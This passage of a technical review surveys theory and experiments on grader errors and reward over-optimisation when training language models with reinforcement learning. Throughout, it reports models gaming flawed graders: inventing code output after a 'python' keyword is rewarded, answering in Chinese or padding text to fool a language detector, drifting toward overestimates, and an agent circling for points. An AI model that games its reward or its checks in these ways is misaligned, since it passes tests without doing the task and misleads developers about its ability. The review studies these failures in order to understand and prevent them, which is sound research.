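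Gao and colleagues then asked whether noise could explain the decline. If the score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, then selecting for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for luck. Each extra point of score brings Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of quality on average, or half a point when the two variances are equal. This fraction can be small but never negative, so under such noise the gold reward would keep rising with the score. Because it fell, they concluded that there were other errors, or noise that violates these assumptions. They expected the main cause to be that optimisation had moved the responses outside the range of the reward model's training data. For instance, a model trained on data where longer answers were better may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. In the terms used here, the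 noise resembles random error, and the bias toward length is a shared flaw that the policy can trigger.

They also found that, at a given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping early. They warn that this could depend on their settings. In the three-type example, the penalty is exactly equivalent to stopping early. The policy that maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence has shares proportional to the starting shares times e^(r_i/λ), which is the same mix that unpenalised training reaches at t = 1/λ. The rows of the last table therefore also give the endpoints under penalties of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A penalty of 0.2 would hold the policy near its best accuracy of 74%, and a weaker one would let it move past that point. But a developer cannot tell which penalty is right without the oracle reward.

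Later work suggests that the curve does not depend on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward, and the same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its general shape.

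The older experiments are only partly helpful for judging the value of more data. Gao and colleagues found that training the grader on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but four times as many new comparisons gave a substantial improvement. These gains came from improving the shared grader, so they provide little evidence about the effect of giving a fixed grader more tasks to score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out that the original study gave no explicit law for the size of the dataset.

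### Errors that are independent but fixed

Independent grader error is harmless only under conditions that the noise argument leaves out. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the grader's error. In their model, X is fixed for each response, as it is with a deterministic reward model, so training can find and repeat whatever the grader overrates.

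The amount of harm depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors falls off. An error is light-tailed if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, yet no more true value than the starting policy.

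Suppose training shifts probability so that responses scoring above a high threshold t come up with probability 1/t. These responses raise the average reward by about 1 or more, whatever t is. If scores above t originally had probability 1/t³, a heavy tail, the shift produces a KL divergence of about 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000. This divergence approaches zero as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme responses. If the original probability was e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence is close to 1 in both cases, so the KL penalty still limits the shift. Kwa and colleagues show that if X and V are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true value without bound.

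Pass/fail graders avoid the extreme version of this problem because no response can earn more than 1, and the paper lists bounded rewards as a way to prevent it. The ordinary version can still occur. Moving an exploit from 2% of responses to all of them requires a KL divergence of log 50, about 3.9, compared with about 1.6 for moving correct answers from 20% to all. A KL penalty weak enough to allow substantial learning on hard tasks will usually allow the exploit as well.

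Their result also qualifies the decomposition over environments. The single-task flaws u_i cancel only for behaviours that the environments share. Within one environment the flaw is fixed, and a policy with enough capacity and enough training passes can learn the wrong answer that a faulty key rewards there. It can do this separately for each of 500 faulty keys. Like X, these errors are fixed, but they are independent of each other. A developer can also accidentally turn random errors into fixed ones by storing a judge's first verdict on a short answer and reusing it whenever the same answer comes up.

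Independence between X and V is the more fragile condition. Without it, selecting for high scores can fail to raise true quality even when the error averages zero at every level of true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normally distributed and the grader scores responses within one standard deviation of the mean with a lot of noise and all others perfectly. Nearly all responses with extremely high scores are then middling ones with large positive errors, and their average true value is no better than that of a response chosen at random.

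The authors examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored random strings of tokens and, for the larger model, also text from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal and hence light-tailed. They also searched for strings that the 7-billion-parameter model overrated. The best was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13, and it would raise reward by less than 0.03. Under their theorem, light tails and errors independent of quality should together have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. They explain the mismatch by arguing that errors in real reward models are not independent of quality, because whatever makes a response score too high also tends to make it worse. They add that they could not search the whole space of responses, and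 that the reward models in the two studies may differ.

### What a learner can find out from corrupted rewards

Grader flaws wouldn't matter much if the policy or the developer could tell which rewards were false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied when that is possible in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, an agent moves between states that each have a true reward and an observed reward, and a state is corrupt if the two differ. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. They distinguish reward corruption from ordinary noise because the observed reward need not be an unbiased estimate of the true one.

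Their first theorem says that without any limit on the possible corruption, every strategy has a worst-case regret (the shortfall from what an agent with full knowledge would earn) at least half as large as that of the worst strategy. The proof pairs every world with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same numbers. The agent must therefore behave identically in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant, so a higher reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other.

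The second theorem shows that an agent that maximises observed reward can end up with an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, even if only a few states are corrupt, good states are plentiful and the agent can go wherever it likes. With 100 such states and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 0.99. An agent that knows about the possibility of corruption and reasons about the true reward does no better in the worst case, because it has no evidence about which states are corrupt. The proof needs only two corrupt states. These worst cases do not estimate what happens in a typical training run, but they show that a low share of faulty verdicts does not by itself guarantee low regret.

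Everitt and colleagues trace the difficulty to the agent learning about a state's reward only by being in that state, so the only evidence about a corrupt state's reward comes from the corrupt state itself. Cross-checking rewards from other states removes the difficulty. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward in finite time provided that it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, most of which must be uncorrupted. The agent's average regret then falls to zero over time.

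A task with a single grader is the counterpart of a self-observing state. Running that grader again repeats the same corrupt observation, and only a grader with different faults adds an independent one. Similarly, in the three-type example, the half of the environments without the flaw cut the exploit's reward from 1 to 0.5.

The theorem assumes, however, that corruption depends on where an observation comes from and not on what it is about. This fits broken sensors better than judges, because a persuasive phrase may fool several judges at once. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine frontier models used as judges were so correlated that the nine amounted to about two independent votes. Nine independent observers can still reach a correct majority when four of them are corrupt, but with only two observers, one corrupt observer is enough to prevent it.

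Everitt and colleagues also find that an agent choosing at random among high-reward states is more robust than one seeking the best state, when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. At the start of the three-type example, 95% of the rewarded responses are correct, so imitating one at random would be a safe policy. On the unsolvable tasks, every rewarded response is an exploit, so choosing at random doesn't help.

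### What the theory still lacks

None of these results describes how the algorithm developers now use behaves with the kind of grader they now build. Everitt and colleagues analyse idealised agents in a small world, Kwa and colleagues analyse which policies are optimal but not which of them training would reach, and Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to measurements. The J analysis describes GRPO with a pass/fail grader, but only for errors that don't depend on the content of the response. Gupta and Joshi find no counterpart to the J analysis for errors that depend on the response and that a policy can learn to trigger. They call this gap the largest open problem in the field and suggest corrupted-reward theory as a starting point.

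Gupta and Joshi cite an idealised analysis in which GRPO raises the policy's probability of success above its starting value. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as they note, the proof holds for any pass/fail reward. "Success" here means passing the grader, so the guarantee covers false positives as well as correct answers.

The three-type example assumes four things that a proper theory would have to supply: how often the policy produces the exploit at the start, how many graders reward it, whether correct answers are within reach, and whether a response can be both correct and exploiting. An audit of the graders can settle only the second, and only for exploits that the auditor has thought of. The others depend on the policy and change as it learns. The example also treats response types as fixed categories, whereas a language model can drift gradually from honest attempts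 into something that the grader overrates. It also leaves out how far a habit learned in one environment carries over to the next, and the size of the shared push c·f depends on this. Gupta and Joshi add that researchers have not yet explored how correlated grading errors interact with the number of rollouts in a group.

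## Experiments that inject random errors

Experimenters can produce exactly the errors that the averaging argument assumes by taking tasks that already have a reliable grader and randomly reversing some of its verdicts during training. They choose the error rates, can measure the oracle reward throughout, and score the trained model with the reliable grader alone. Several groups have done this with language models on short programs, school arithmetic and competition mathematics. Most find that models still learn despite a good deal of random error, but their estimates of the lost performance range from a fraction of a point to a complete collapse.

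### Moving J through zero

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that the sign of J decides the direction of training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on Python programming tasks for two passes through the collection, and repeated the training with graders whose J ranged from positive to negative. On validation tasks, the share of single attempts that passed rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The fall is stronger evidence than the rise, because almost any training can raise a score by teaching a model the expected format. It is hard to see why accuracy would decline systematically unless the model is learning from the reversed verdicts.

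The size of the effect also fits the theory fairly well. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, against 20.8% with correct verdicts. From a starting score of about 13%, the noisy runs gained roughly 40% and 20% as much as the clean run in the same number of steps. The advantage gap J/σ at that starting score is 52% and 23% of its clean value, respectively.

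### Reversing whole groups or single rollouts

Plesner and colleagues used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. They trained on 374 problems and validated on 90. The reward was the share of the three tests that a program passed. They used 16 rollouts per group and no KL penalty. Their main model, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.487 before training.

The main experiment used a single random draw to reverse every test result for all 16 rollouts with probability p. The table shows the average validation reward at two fixed points late in training.

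| Share of groups reversed (p) | J | Training runs | Late validation reward | Difference from clean in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
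| 50% | 0.0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At error rates up to 20%, the average loss is below one point. The revised version, from September 2026, stresses that the intervals are consistent with larger losses and cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. The loss grows steeply between 30% and 40%, where J is still positive. At 50%, the runs differed very widely, as expected of a policy that drifts without direction.

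The damage from noise also depends on the measure. At 40% noise, the best share of single attempts that passed all three tests was 0.756, compared with 0.814 for clean training. But the chance that at least one of 16 attempts passed was 0.894 in both cases. The model trained on noisy verdicts could still solve about as many problems, but less reliably.

Next they held the rate at 10% and varied what each random draw reverses. The table gives the validation reward at the end of training.

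| What one random draw reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

At the same error rate, errors drawn separately for each rollout harm training more than errors that reverse a whole group. Most of these cells come from only one or two runs, so the effect sizes are rough, but arithmetic suggests a reason. If each group has a 10% chance of having all its verdicts reversed, about 90% of groups contain no errors. If each of a group's 16 rollouts has its own 10% chance of reversal, 81% of groups contain at least one wrong verdict. The difference matters most on problems that the policy has nearly mastered. If all 16 rollouts are correct, reversing every verdict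 still leaves them equal, so the step changes nothing. If only one verdict is reversed, that correct program gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26 each.

The authors also ran the experiment on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with correct verdicts, to 0.604 with 5% of groups reversed, and to 0.603 with 30% reversed. Each figure is the best score from a single run, and the total gain is only about six points, so the test could hardly have detected a moderate loss from the reversals.

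### Small and large losses on mathematics

Studies on mathematics disagree more. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed every verdict on some questions and trained with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% when the verdicts were correct. The noisy run therefore achieved 95% of the clean gain at J = 0.2. However, the starting score is very low for a model that training can bring to 76%, so much of the rise probably came from learning to format answers so that the checker could read them.

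Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, ran a small controlled test while evaluating a new training method. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO, no KL penalty and groups of eight, and averaged the scores over three runs and six mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 48.4% without injected errors, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. The losses were small but grew with the error rate, as 5% of either error lowered the score less than 10% did.

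The large losses come from other models and other training settings. Lv and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when they reversed the grades on 30% of questions, although in theory the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several models with independent errors on each response and found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their setup had a fixed number of passes, a KL penalty and no clipping of the probability ratio. When they restored clipping in a short test, the noisy runs improved by about 6 points, so the setup caused part of the loss.

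Cai and colleagues likewise kept a KL penalty. They trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and averaged five runs for each result. Without correction for the noise, training ended at a lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-C, a set of school science questions that were not part of its training. Some of the noise in that study depended on the format of the answer, so random error may not account for all of the drop. Still, a developer who checks only mathematics scores could miss such a loss.

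Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement, and they tend to occur together. The studies with small losses reversed the verdicts on whole groups or questions, or kept error rates at 10% or below. Those with large losses mostly added errors to single responses at higher rates and used a KL penalty, which according to the theory lowers the accuracy at which training settles. The Llama collapse doesn't fit this pattern, because Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions. The model may have been unstable even without errors. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct verdicts, its reward peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505. With 10% of groups reversed, it peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542. This instability makes the model poorly suited to measuring the effect of grader errors.

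### Whether more rollouts make up for the errors

Random grader errors should increase the compute that training needs. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to measure by how much. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. They varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, each from 0% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points, and tested every combination with 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem. This took 108 runs per model, one for each configuration. Each run made one pass through the problems and used a KL penalty.

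Accuracy fell as the error rates rose, and it fell most when both rates were high. More rollouts helped at every level of noise but did not remove the gap between noisy and clean runs. The paper concludes that compute and grader quality are not interchangeable, and that this limits the claim that noise affects only the rate of learning.

They summarise the results for the larger model in a fitted equation. With a for the false-positive rate, b for the false-negative rate and G for the number of rollouts, it reads

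accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.565a + 0.577b − 0.936a² − 1.052b² − 1.978ab + 0.0344 log₂ G

In the fitted equation, going from 8 to 32 rollouts adds 6.9 points whatever the error rates are. The equation therefore assumes that the number of rollouts does not affect the gap between a clean and a noisy run, so the fit cannot show whether more rollouts narrow it.

The error terms are more interesting. The coefficients of a² and b² are nearly equal, and the coefficient of ab is about twice as large, as in the expansion of (a + b)². The two linear coefficients are nearly equal as well. Since a + b is 1 − J, the equation is approximately

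accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.57(1 − J) − 0.99(1 − J)² + 0.0344 log₂ G

Although the authors disagree with the theory about endpoints, their data support its claim that the two error rates act mainly through J. Oddly, the formula puts the highest accuracy at J ≈ 0.71, with a return to the clean level only at J ≈ 0.42. This is most likely because a parabola cannot follow a curve that stays flat and then drops steeply, so it rises where it should be level. The authors advise caution about this optimum because they had one run per configuration.

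The results differ in an appendix that extends the range to between 4 and 64 rollouts, for equal rates of both errors. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64 rollouts with 30% errors beat 4 rollouts with correct verdicts, and on the smaller model 64 rollouts won even with 40% errors. In theory, restoring the signal-to-noise ratio takes 1/J² times as many rollouts, or about 6 times as many at 30% errors and 25 times at 40%. The noisy runs had 16 times as many. The clean runs of the larger model also levelled off at high rollout counts. The paper's interpretation is that the model had reached its capacity.

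In the main grid, where both runs get the same compute, the run with correct verdicts does better. In the appendix, where the noisy run gets much more compute, it can overtake the clean run. The appendix comparison is the relevant one for a developer choosing between a few carefully graded environments and many cheap ones, although its clean run used only 4 rollouts per problem, which makes it a weak baseline.

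Neither result refutes "rate, not fate", because extra rollouts do not replace the extra steps that noisy training needs. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped every run after one pass because the training reward had levelled off. They observed that noisy runs take many more steps to reach their final level, and they say they did not explore the trade-off between steps and errors. However, the training reward is a poor measure of progress under heavy noise because it equals a + J × accuracy. With 40% errors of both kinds, a real gain of 10 points in accuracy raises it by only 2. The KL penalty would also leave a gap at the endpoint.

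### Which kind of error costs more

Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, and recommend reducing them first. Gupta and Joshi interpret Rad's experiments as showing the opposite, and Fu and colleagues also found false positives more harmful. How often the policy was correct helps reconcile these studies. For equal J, the advantage gap J/σ is smaller with false positives than with false negatives when fewer than half of the responses are correct, and the reverse holds when more than half are.

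| Study and model | Share of responses correct | Effect of false positives | Effect of false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, 3B, J = 0.3 | 13% at the start, 21% after clean training | −6.2 points | −4.8 points |
| Fu and colleagues, 1.5B, 10% errors | 29% early, 45% late in training | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 0.5B, 50% errors | 40% to 53% after clean training | −14.1 | −9.7 |
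| Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 1.5B, 50% errors | 61% to 68% after clean training | +4.9 | +2.6 |

The last two rows come from the fitted equations, and the hump described above affects the positive entries, so only the difference between the columns is meaningful. The shares for Fu and colleagues come from runs of their new method, which learns from the same verdicts. In the first three rows, the policy was right less than or about half the time, and false positives did more harm. The last row is the only one where the policy was mostly right, and the only one where false negatives look worse, by 2.3 points.

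That difference is too small to support a recommendation. Plesner and colleagues ran each of 25 combinations of the two rates once. In their design, swapping the two rates does not change the distribution of advantages, so any difference between such a pair of settings is almost entirely chance. These differences reach 2.6 points, which shows how much single runs can vary.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues cite the Plesner paper for the idea that false negatives deprive the policy of informative updates while false positives act as a useful perturbation. The revised version of that paper supports neither claim. It states that the grid cannot separate the two kinds of error and that any benefit from noise remains untested. The equation from Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conflicts with the claim that false negatives hurt from the start. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, false negatives alone raise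 predicted accuracy by up to 7.9 points, almost as much as the 8.5 for false positives alone.

A set of tasks meant to challenge a model will consist largely of ones it usually fails, at least at first, so false positives are a bigger concern.

### The trouble with Qwen models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models or models built on them, and these can improve for reasons unrelated to the verdicts. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that Qwen models can learn mathematics from incorrect reward signals, including random rewards. So even if a noisy run ends close to the clean run, we can't conclude that the model learned from the remaining correct verdicts.

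Researchers disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the roles of clipping and of the balance between trying new answers and repeating familiar ones. The clipping term that Plesner and colleagues derived is not zero at p = 0.5, so training on random verdicts is different from no training. Another possible cause is any part of the reward that is not randomized, such as the format penalty Plesner and colleagues used. Zhu and Kang, however, argue that noise does hurt these models.

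A run at J = 0 is a sensible control because it shows how much a model gains when the verdicts carry no information. At least four of the studies include one. Rad and colleagues saw no systematic improvement at J = 0, and Lv and colleagues reported no learning with the verdicts reversed on half of the questions. In the grid of Mitsuhashi and colleagues, the runs with 50% errors of both kinds are also at J = 0. With 8 rollouts, the fitted equation gives about 19% for the larger model in those runs, against 61% with correct verdicts. The confound therefore seems weak in those three setups. In the MBPP experiments, uninformative verdicts produced a temporary gain. With the verdicts reversed for half the groups, Qwen3 8B reached an average peak of 0.599, up from 0.487 before training, but its late average of 0.355 was below the untrained score. The format penalty is the obvious candidate for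 the cause. At the peak, training with 40% of groups reversed kept 80% of the clean gain when measured from the untrained model, and 72% when measured from the J = 0 peak.

Results from other model families are few and mixed. GLM4 9B did as well with verdicts reversed in 10% of groups as with correct verdicts. Llama models did badly with noise in two studies, though in a third they were unstable even without it. The evidence that random errors do little harm is therefore strongest for the one family in which researchers also have most reason to doubt what models learn from the reward.

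### What redrawn errors cannot show

Plesner and colleagues sampled 48 problems for each round of rollouts, so over 260 rounds the model saw each of the 374 training problems about 33 times, with new noise each time. Their result at p = 0.2 therefore doesn't show that 20% faulty answer keys are acceptable, because a faulty key would repeat the same error every time.

The injected errors also give the policy no flaw to exploit, so the tolerance figures are close to the best case for a grader with the same J.

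The experiments also did not test the main argument for cheap environments, which is that more tasks compensate for a weaker signal, in proportion to J√N. Plesner and colleagues used the same 374 problems throughout, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues used the same collection of arithmetic problems, varying only the number of attempts at each. (In preliminary runs, a larger batch of problems per step made little difference.) Neither experiment compared a small collection of well-graded tasks with a large collection of badly graded ones, so it is still a prediction that developers can make up for worse grading with more tasks.

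Two runs hint at what happens when grader errors are not random. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. They used the judge's least random setting, so its mistakes depended mainly on the code it read. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 rounds and then declined to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. The 0.704 peak is lower than the 0.817 the model reached with 40% of groups reversed at random.

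The smaller judge accepted more than 90% of correct work, and its F1 score, a common summary of how well a classifier finds the positive cases, was between 0.72 and 0.85. A judge that accepted everything would have an F1 score in the same range if between 56% and 74% of the verdicts should have been passes, so the smaller judge's J could have been close to zero. The judge may have been barely able to tell correct work from incorrect work, or the policy may have learned what the judge overrates. With one run per judge and no measurement on a shared set of responses, the authors do not choose between these explanations. Separating them requires a grader whose flaw the experimenter has designed.

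## Experiments that plant a repeatable flaw in the grader

Experimenters can study systematic grading errors by giving a perfect grader a rule that makes it misjudge every response with a chosen feature. Egashira and colleagues did this with their decimal arithmetic task and tested random errors in the same setting for comparison.

### Arithmetic with one planted error

Each problem was a sum of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, from Reasoning Gym, a library of automatically generated tasks. The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, two base models, which can continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Training ran for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four rollouts each, so each model trained on 32,000 different problems. Anything a model learned about the grader was useful in later steps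 only if it applied to new problems.

Graders with random errors passed 20% or 50% of wrong responses, or failed 20% or 50% of correct ones. Graders with systematic false negatives rejected correct answers that contained a common mark for setting off a formula, or those that lacked it. Some graders with systematic false positives accepted answers whose error was less than 0.1 times the true answer, or less than the true answer itself. Others accepted any response that contained a particular word, either "Certainly" or "python". The table gives the share of single attempts that were correct on 500 new problems after training.

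| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: 20% of wrong responses pass | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random: 50% of wrong responses pass | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: 20% of correct responses fail | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random: 50% of correct responses fail | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Correct responses fail if they contain the formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct responses fail if they lack the formula mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
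| Answers within 0.1 times the true value pass | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Answers within 1 times the true value pass | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Responses containing "Certainly" pass | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Responses containing "python" pass | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Qwen ended within 3.4 points of clean training in all of these runs. OLMo lost more, and two of its runs were still 8.9 and 13.5 points short when training stopped.

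In the most extreme test of systematic false negatives, the grader rejected every answer written in English, which at the start of training included nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than in clean training.

When the grader accepted near misses, accuracy rose and then plateaued. It rose at first because getting closer to the right answer is also a step towards getting it right. By about step 50, after 3,200 problems, the false-positive rate had risen to nearly 1. From then on, all four responses in almost every group passed, so there were almost no differences in reward to learn from.

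Part of the accuracy lost at a plateau is on problems the model can still solve, but less reliably. Given 16 attempts at each problem, Qwen trained with the "Certainly" flaw solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training. For OLMo the gap remained wide, at 82.6% compared with 96.2%.

With "python", accuracy fell far below its starting level, because training reinforced the whole way of answering that came with the rewarded word. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the front and then did the sum properly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code it could not run, then invented the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054.

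These patterns held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms. OLMo3-32B, trained for 250 steps, showed the same delay, plateau and collapse.

### Why one keyword stalls training and another ruins it

Egashira and colleagues trace the difference between the two keywords to their conditional advantage. For a trigger t, let S_t be the set of responses that contain it, and let A*(y_i) be the advantage of response y_i computed from the oracle reward. Then

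C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y_i), summed over the responses in S_t

In a group of eight with two correct responses, the oracle advantages are +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. A phrase that appears in one correct response and one wrong one has C = +0.58, while one that appears only in wrong responses has C = −0.58. C doesn't depend on the faulty grader's verdicts, so it measures only whether responses with the trigger tend to be better or worse than the rest.

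To test whether C predicts the outcome, the authors sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and listed the three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. After filtering, 149 phrases remained, 30 of them with positive C. They trained a separate model for each of those 30 and for a random quarter of the other 119, each time with a grader that passed any response containing the phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

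| Phrase that always passes | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with positive C spread whether or not they were common, because they came with correct work, and training then levelled off. The effect of phrases with negative C depended on how common they were. "Reason step by" was common, and the model ended up repeating its instructions without giving an answer. "Let me verify" was less common and died out, leaving accuracy close to the clean level.

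The four examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss follows the product of conditional advantage (C) and starting frequency. "Add the first" has a positive product and ended at 0.72, while "let me verify" and "reason step by" both have negative products, yet one ended above 0.72 and the other below. The sign of C indicates whether a takeover preserves or destroys accuracy. For phrases with negative C, the starting frequency helps determine whether a takeover happens.

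The disappearance of "let me verify" is harder to explain than the paper suggests. Its explanation is that the oracle reward does not reinforce such phrases, but the model was trained on the faulty grader, which passed every response with the phrase and a much smaller share of responses overall. According to the growth equation, responses with the phrase should therefore have spread. However, the equation treats responses as fixed types, and a reward for a whole response may do little to strengthen three words in the middle of it.

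The effect of a trigger also depends on how often the grader rewards it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the keyword runs with graders that accepted the trigger only some of the time. At 80%, "python" no longer caused a full collapse. Accuracy in the Qwen run began to collapse, started to recover at around step 100 and ended at a middling level. At 50%, neither model exploited the flaw, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect grader. The growth equation predicts this course, since correct answers eventually raise the average reward above the trigger's expected reward. Gupta and Joshi attribute the lack of exploitation at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity comes from the oracle reward and doesn't change with how often the faulty grader rewards the trigger.

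### An error region on one side of the answer

The near-miss graders accepted answers both above and below the true value. Egashira and colleagues cut this region in half, so that the grader accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. These graders made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, especially with OLMo. The false-positive rate still rose to nearly 1.

Suppose the answer is 1,000 and the policy's estimates scatter around a central value with a standard deviation of 50. If the grader accepts anything from 900 to 1,100, estimates centred on 1,000 pass 95% of the time and any other centre does worse, so this lenient grader still rewards aiming for the right answer. If the grader accepts only 1,000 to 1,100, estimates centred on 1,000 pass 48% of the time and estimates centred on 1,050 pass 68% of the time, so the policy gains by consistently overestimating.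 These numbers are only an illustration, but they fit the paper's claim that a one-sided region pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating. A developer who compared the graders by their initial error rates would have chosen the one-sided grader, which is the more harmful of the two.

The same flaw can also affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, collapsed under near-miss graders at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.0001, where it reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not lead it to improve. That would explain why its performance failed to improve, but not why it collapsed.

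### Hidden keywords and honest reward

The rarest phrase in the OLMo runs still occurred in one response out of twenty. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes tests with much rarer triggers. The company, which provides tools for reinforcement learning, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps on short writing tasks and secretly rewarded a particular word. The reward was

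(1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

where "visible" is the score on the stated task, "hidden" is 1 if the response contains the secret word, and w is the weight of the secret part. In one set of runs, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, and only the word changed.

| Secret word | Share of responses with the word before training | Steps until half of responses contained it |
|---|---|---|
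| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Each halving of the starting frequency added about three steps between "whisper" and "midnight", and about fifteen between "midnight" and "ocean". A slowdown for rare types fits Rad and colleagues' equation, which multiplies the push towards each type of response by that type's share. The frequencies of the rarest words are uncertain because they are based on one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples (0.16%, 0.31% and 0.47%).

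Prime Intellect concludes that no flaw is rare enough to be safe, and that rare exploits only take longer to learn. The experiment supports this for a word that appears once in 640 responses. With a batch size of 128, a run of 100 steps produces about 12,800 responses, so a trigger that appears once in a million would have about a 1% chance of appearing at all. Rewarding "Tuesday" also made the word "iron" more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, apparently because stories that mention a weekday are of a different kind. The grader did not directly reward these changes, just as it did not directly reward the code that came with "python".

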